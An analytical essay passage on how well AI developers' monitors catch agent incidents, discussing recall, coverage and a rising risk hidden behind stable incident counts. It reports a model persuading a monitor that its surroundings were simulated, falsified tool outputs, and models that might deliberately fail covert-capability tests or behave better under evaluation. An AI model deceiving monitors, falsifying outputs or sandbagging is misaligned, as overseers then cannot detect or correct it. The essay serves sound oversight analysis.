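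The column for five incidents corresponds to Anthropic's reasoning about repeated attempts and depends on the misses being independent, which they may not be. In a single run, Anthropic's offline monitor repeatedly accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. If the monitor accepts the same excuse every time, five incidents are no easier to catch than one, and the analyst should use the first column even for a model that misbehaves often.

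Recall also depends on coverage, because a monitor cannot catch incidents in runs it doesn't cover. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's offline monitoring was incomplete, and that Anthropic had no monitoring record of one incident and so could not confirm it was harmless. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its most advanced models. A clean record from after that date should therefore be stronger evidence of low risk than an earlier one.

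Old ratings can also be wrong. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering a gap in its safety filters that it had missed for eleven months. In a review included in the August report, Claude found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and published them. It deserves some credit for that and for raising the misalignment rating, which senior staff had argued about. Readers of the report still have to trust Anthropic about how often its monitors miss things.

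### If models become better at leaving no trace

All of these estimates assume that an incident leaves evidence that a good search could find. Incidents have mostly left such evidence so far, even the falsified tool outputs in OpenAI's transcripts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to fool or disable Anthropic's monitors if those monitors also covered the models' notes and reasoning.

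If models get better at hiding incidents, recall will fall, and people may not notice. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 serious incidents in one year and its searches find 80% of them. The next year the agents cause 40, but the searches find only 20%. The company reports 8 incidents both years, so its risk appears stable although it has quadrupled. Recall measured on the first year's incidents would not reveal the change, because those incidents were easier to find.

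As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes in its August report that many of the report's other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, and that it is concerned it may have misjudged those capabilities. Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that harm from an unknown, widespread kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If the misalignment is widespread and still unknown, Anthropic's monitoring has already failed to detect it, so there is little reason to expect the same monitoring to limit the harm.

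Developers can test for covert capabilities directly, for example by asking a model to do something forbidden without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's claim rests partly on its models being bad at this. But a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose, so the result is most trustworthy for models not yet good at hiding. Anthropic expects auditing to become harder as models learn to recognise evaluations and behave better during them.

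A company could then no longer rate risk as low mainly because it had found no incidents. It would need evidence that does not depend on catching the model misbehaving, such as proof that an agent had no route to the internet, no valid credentials and no way to alter the logs on other systems.
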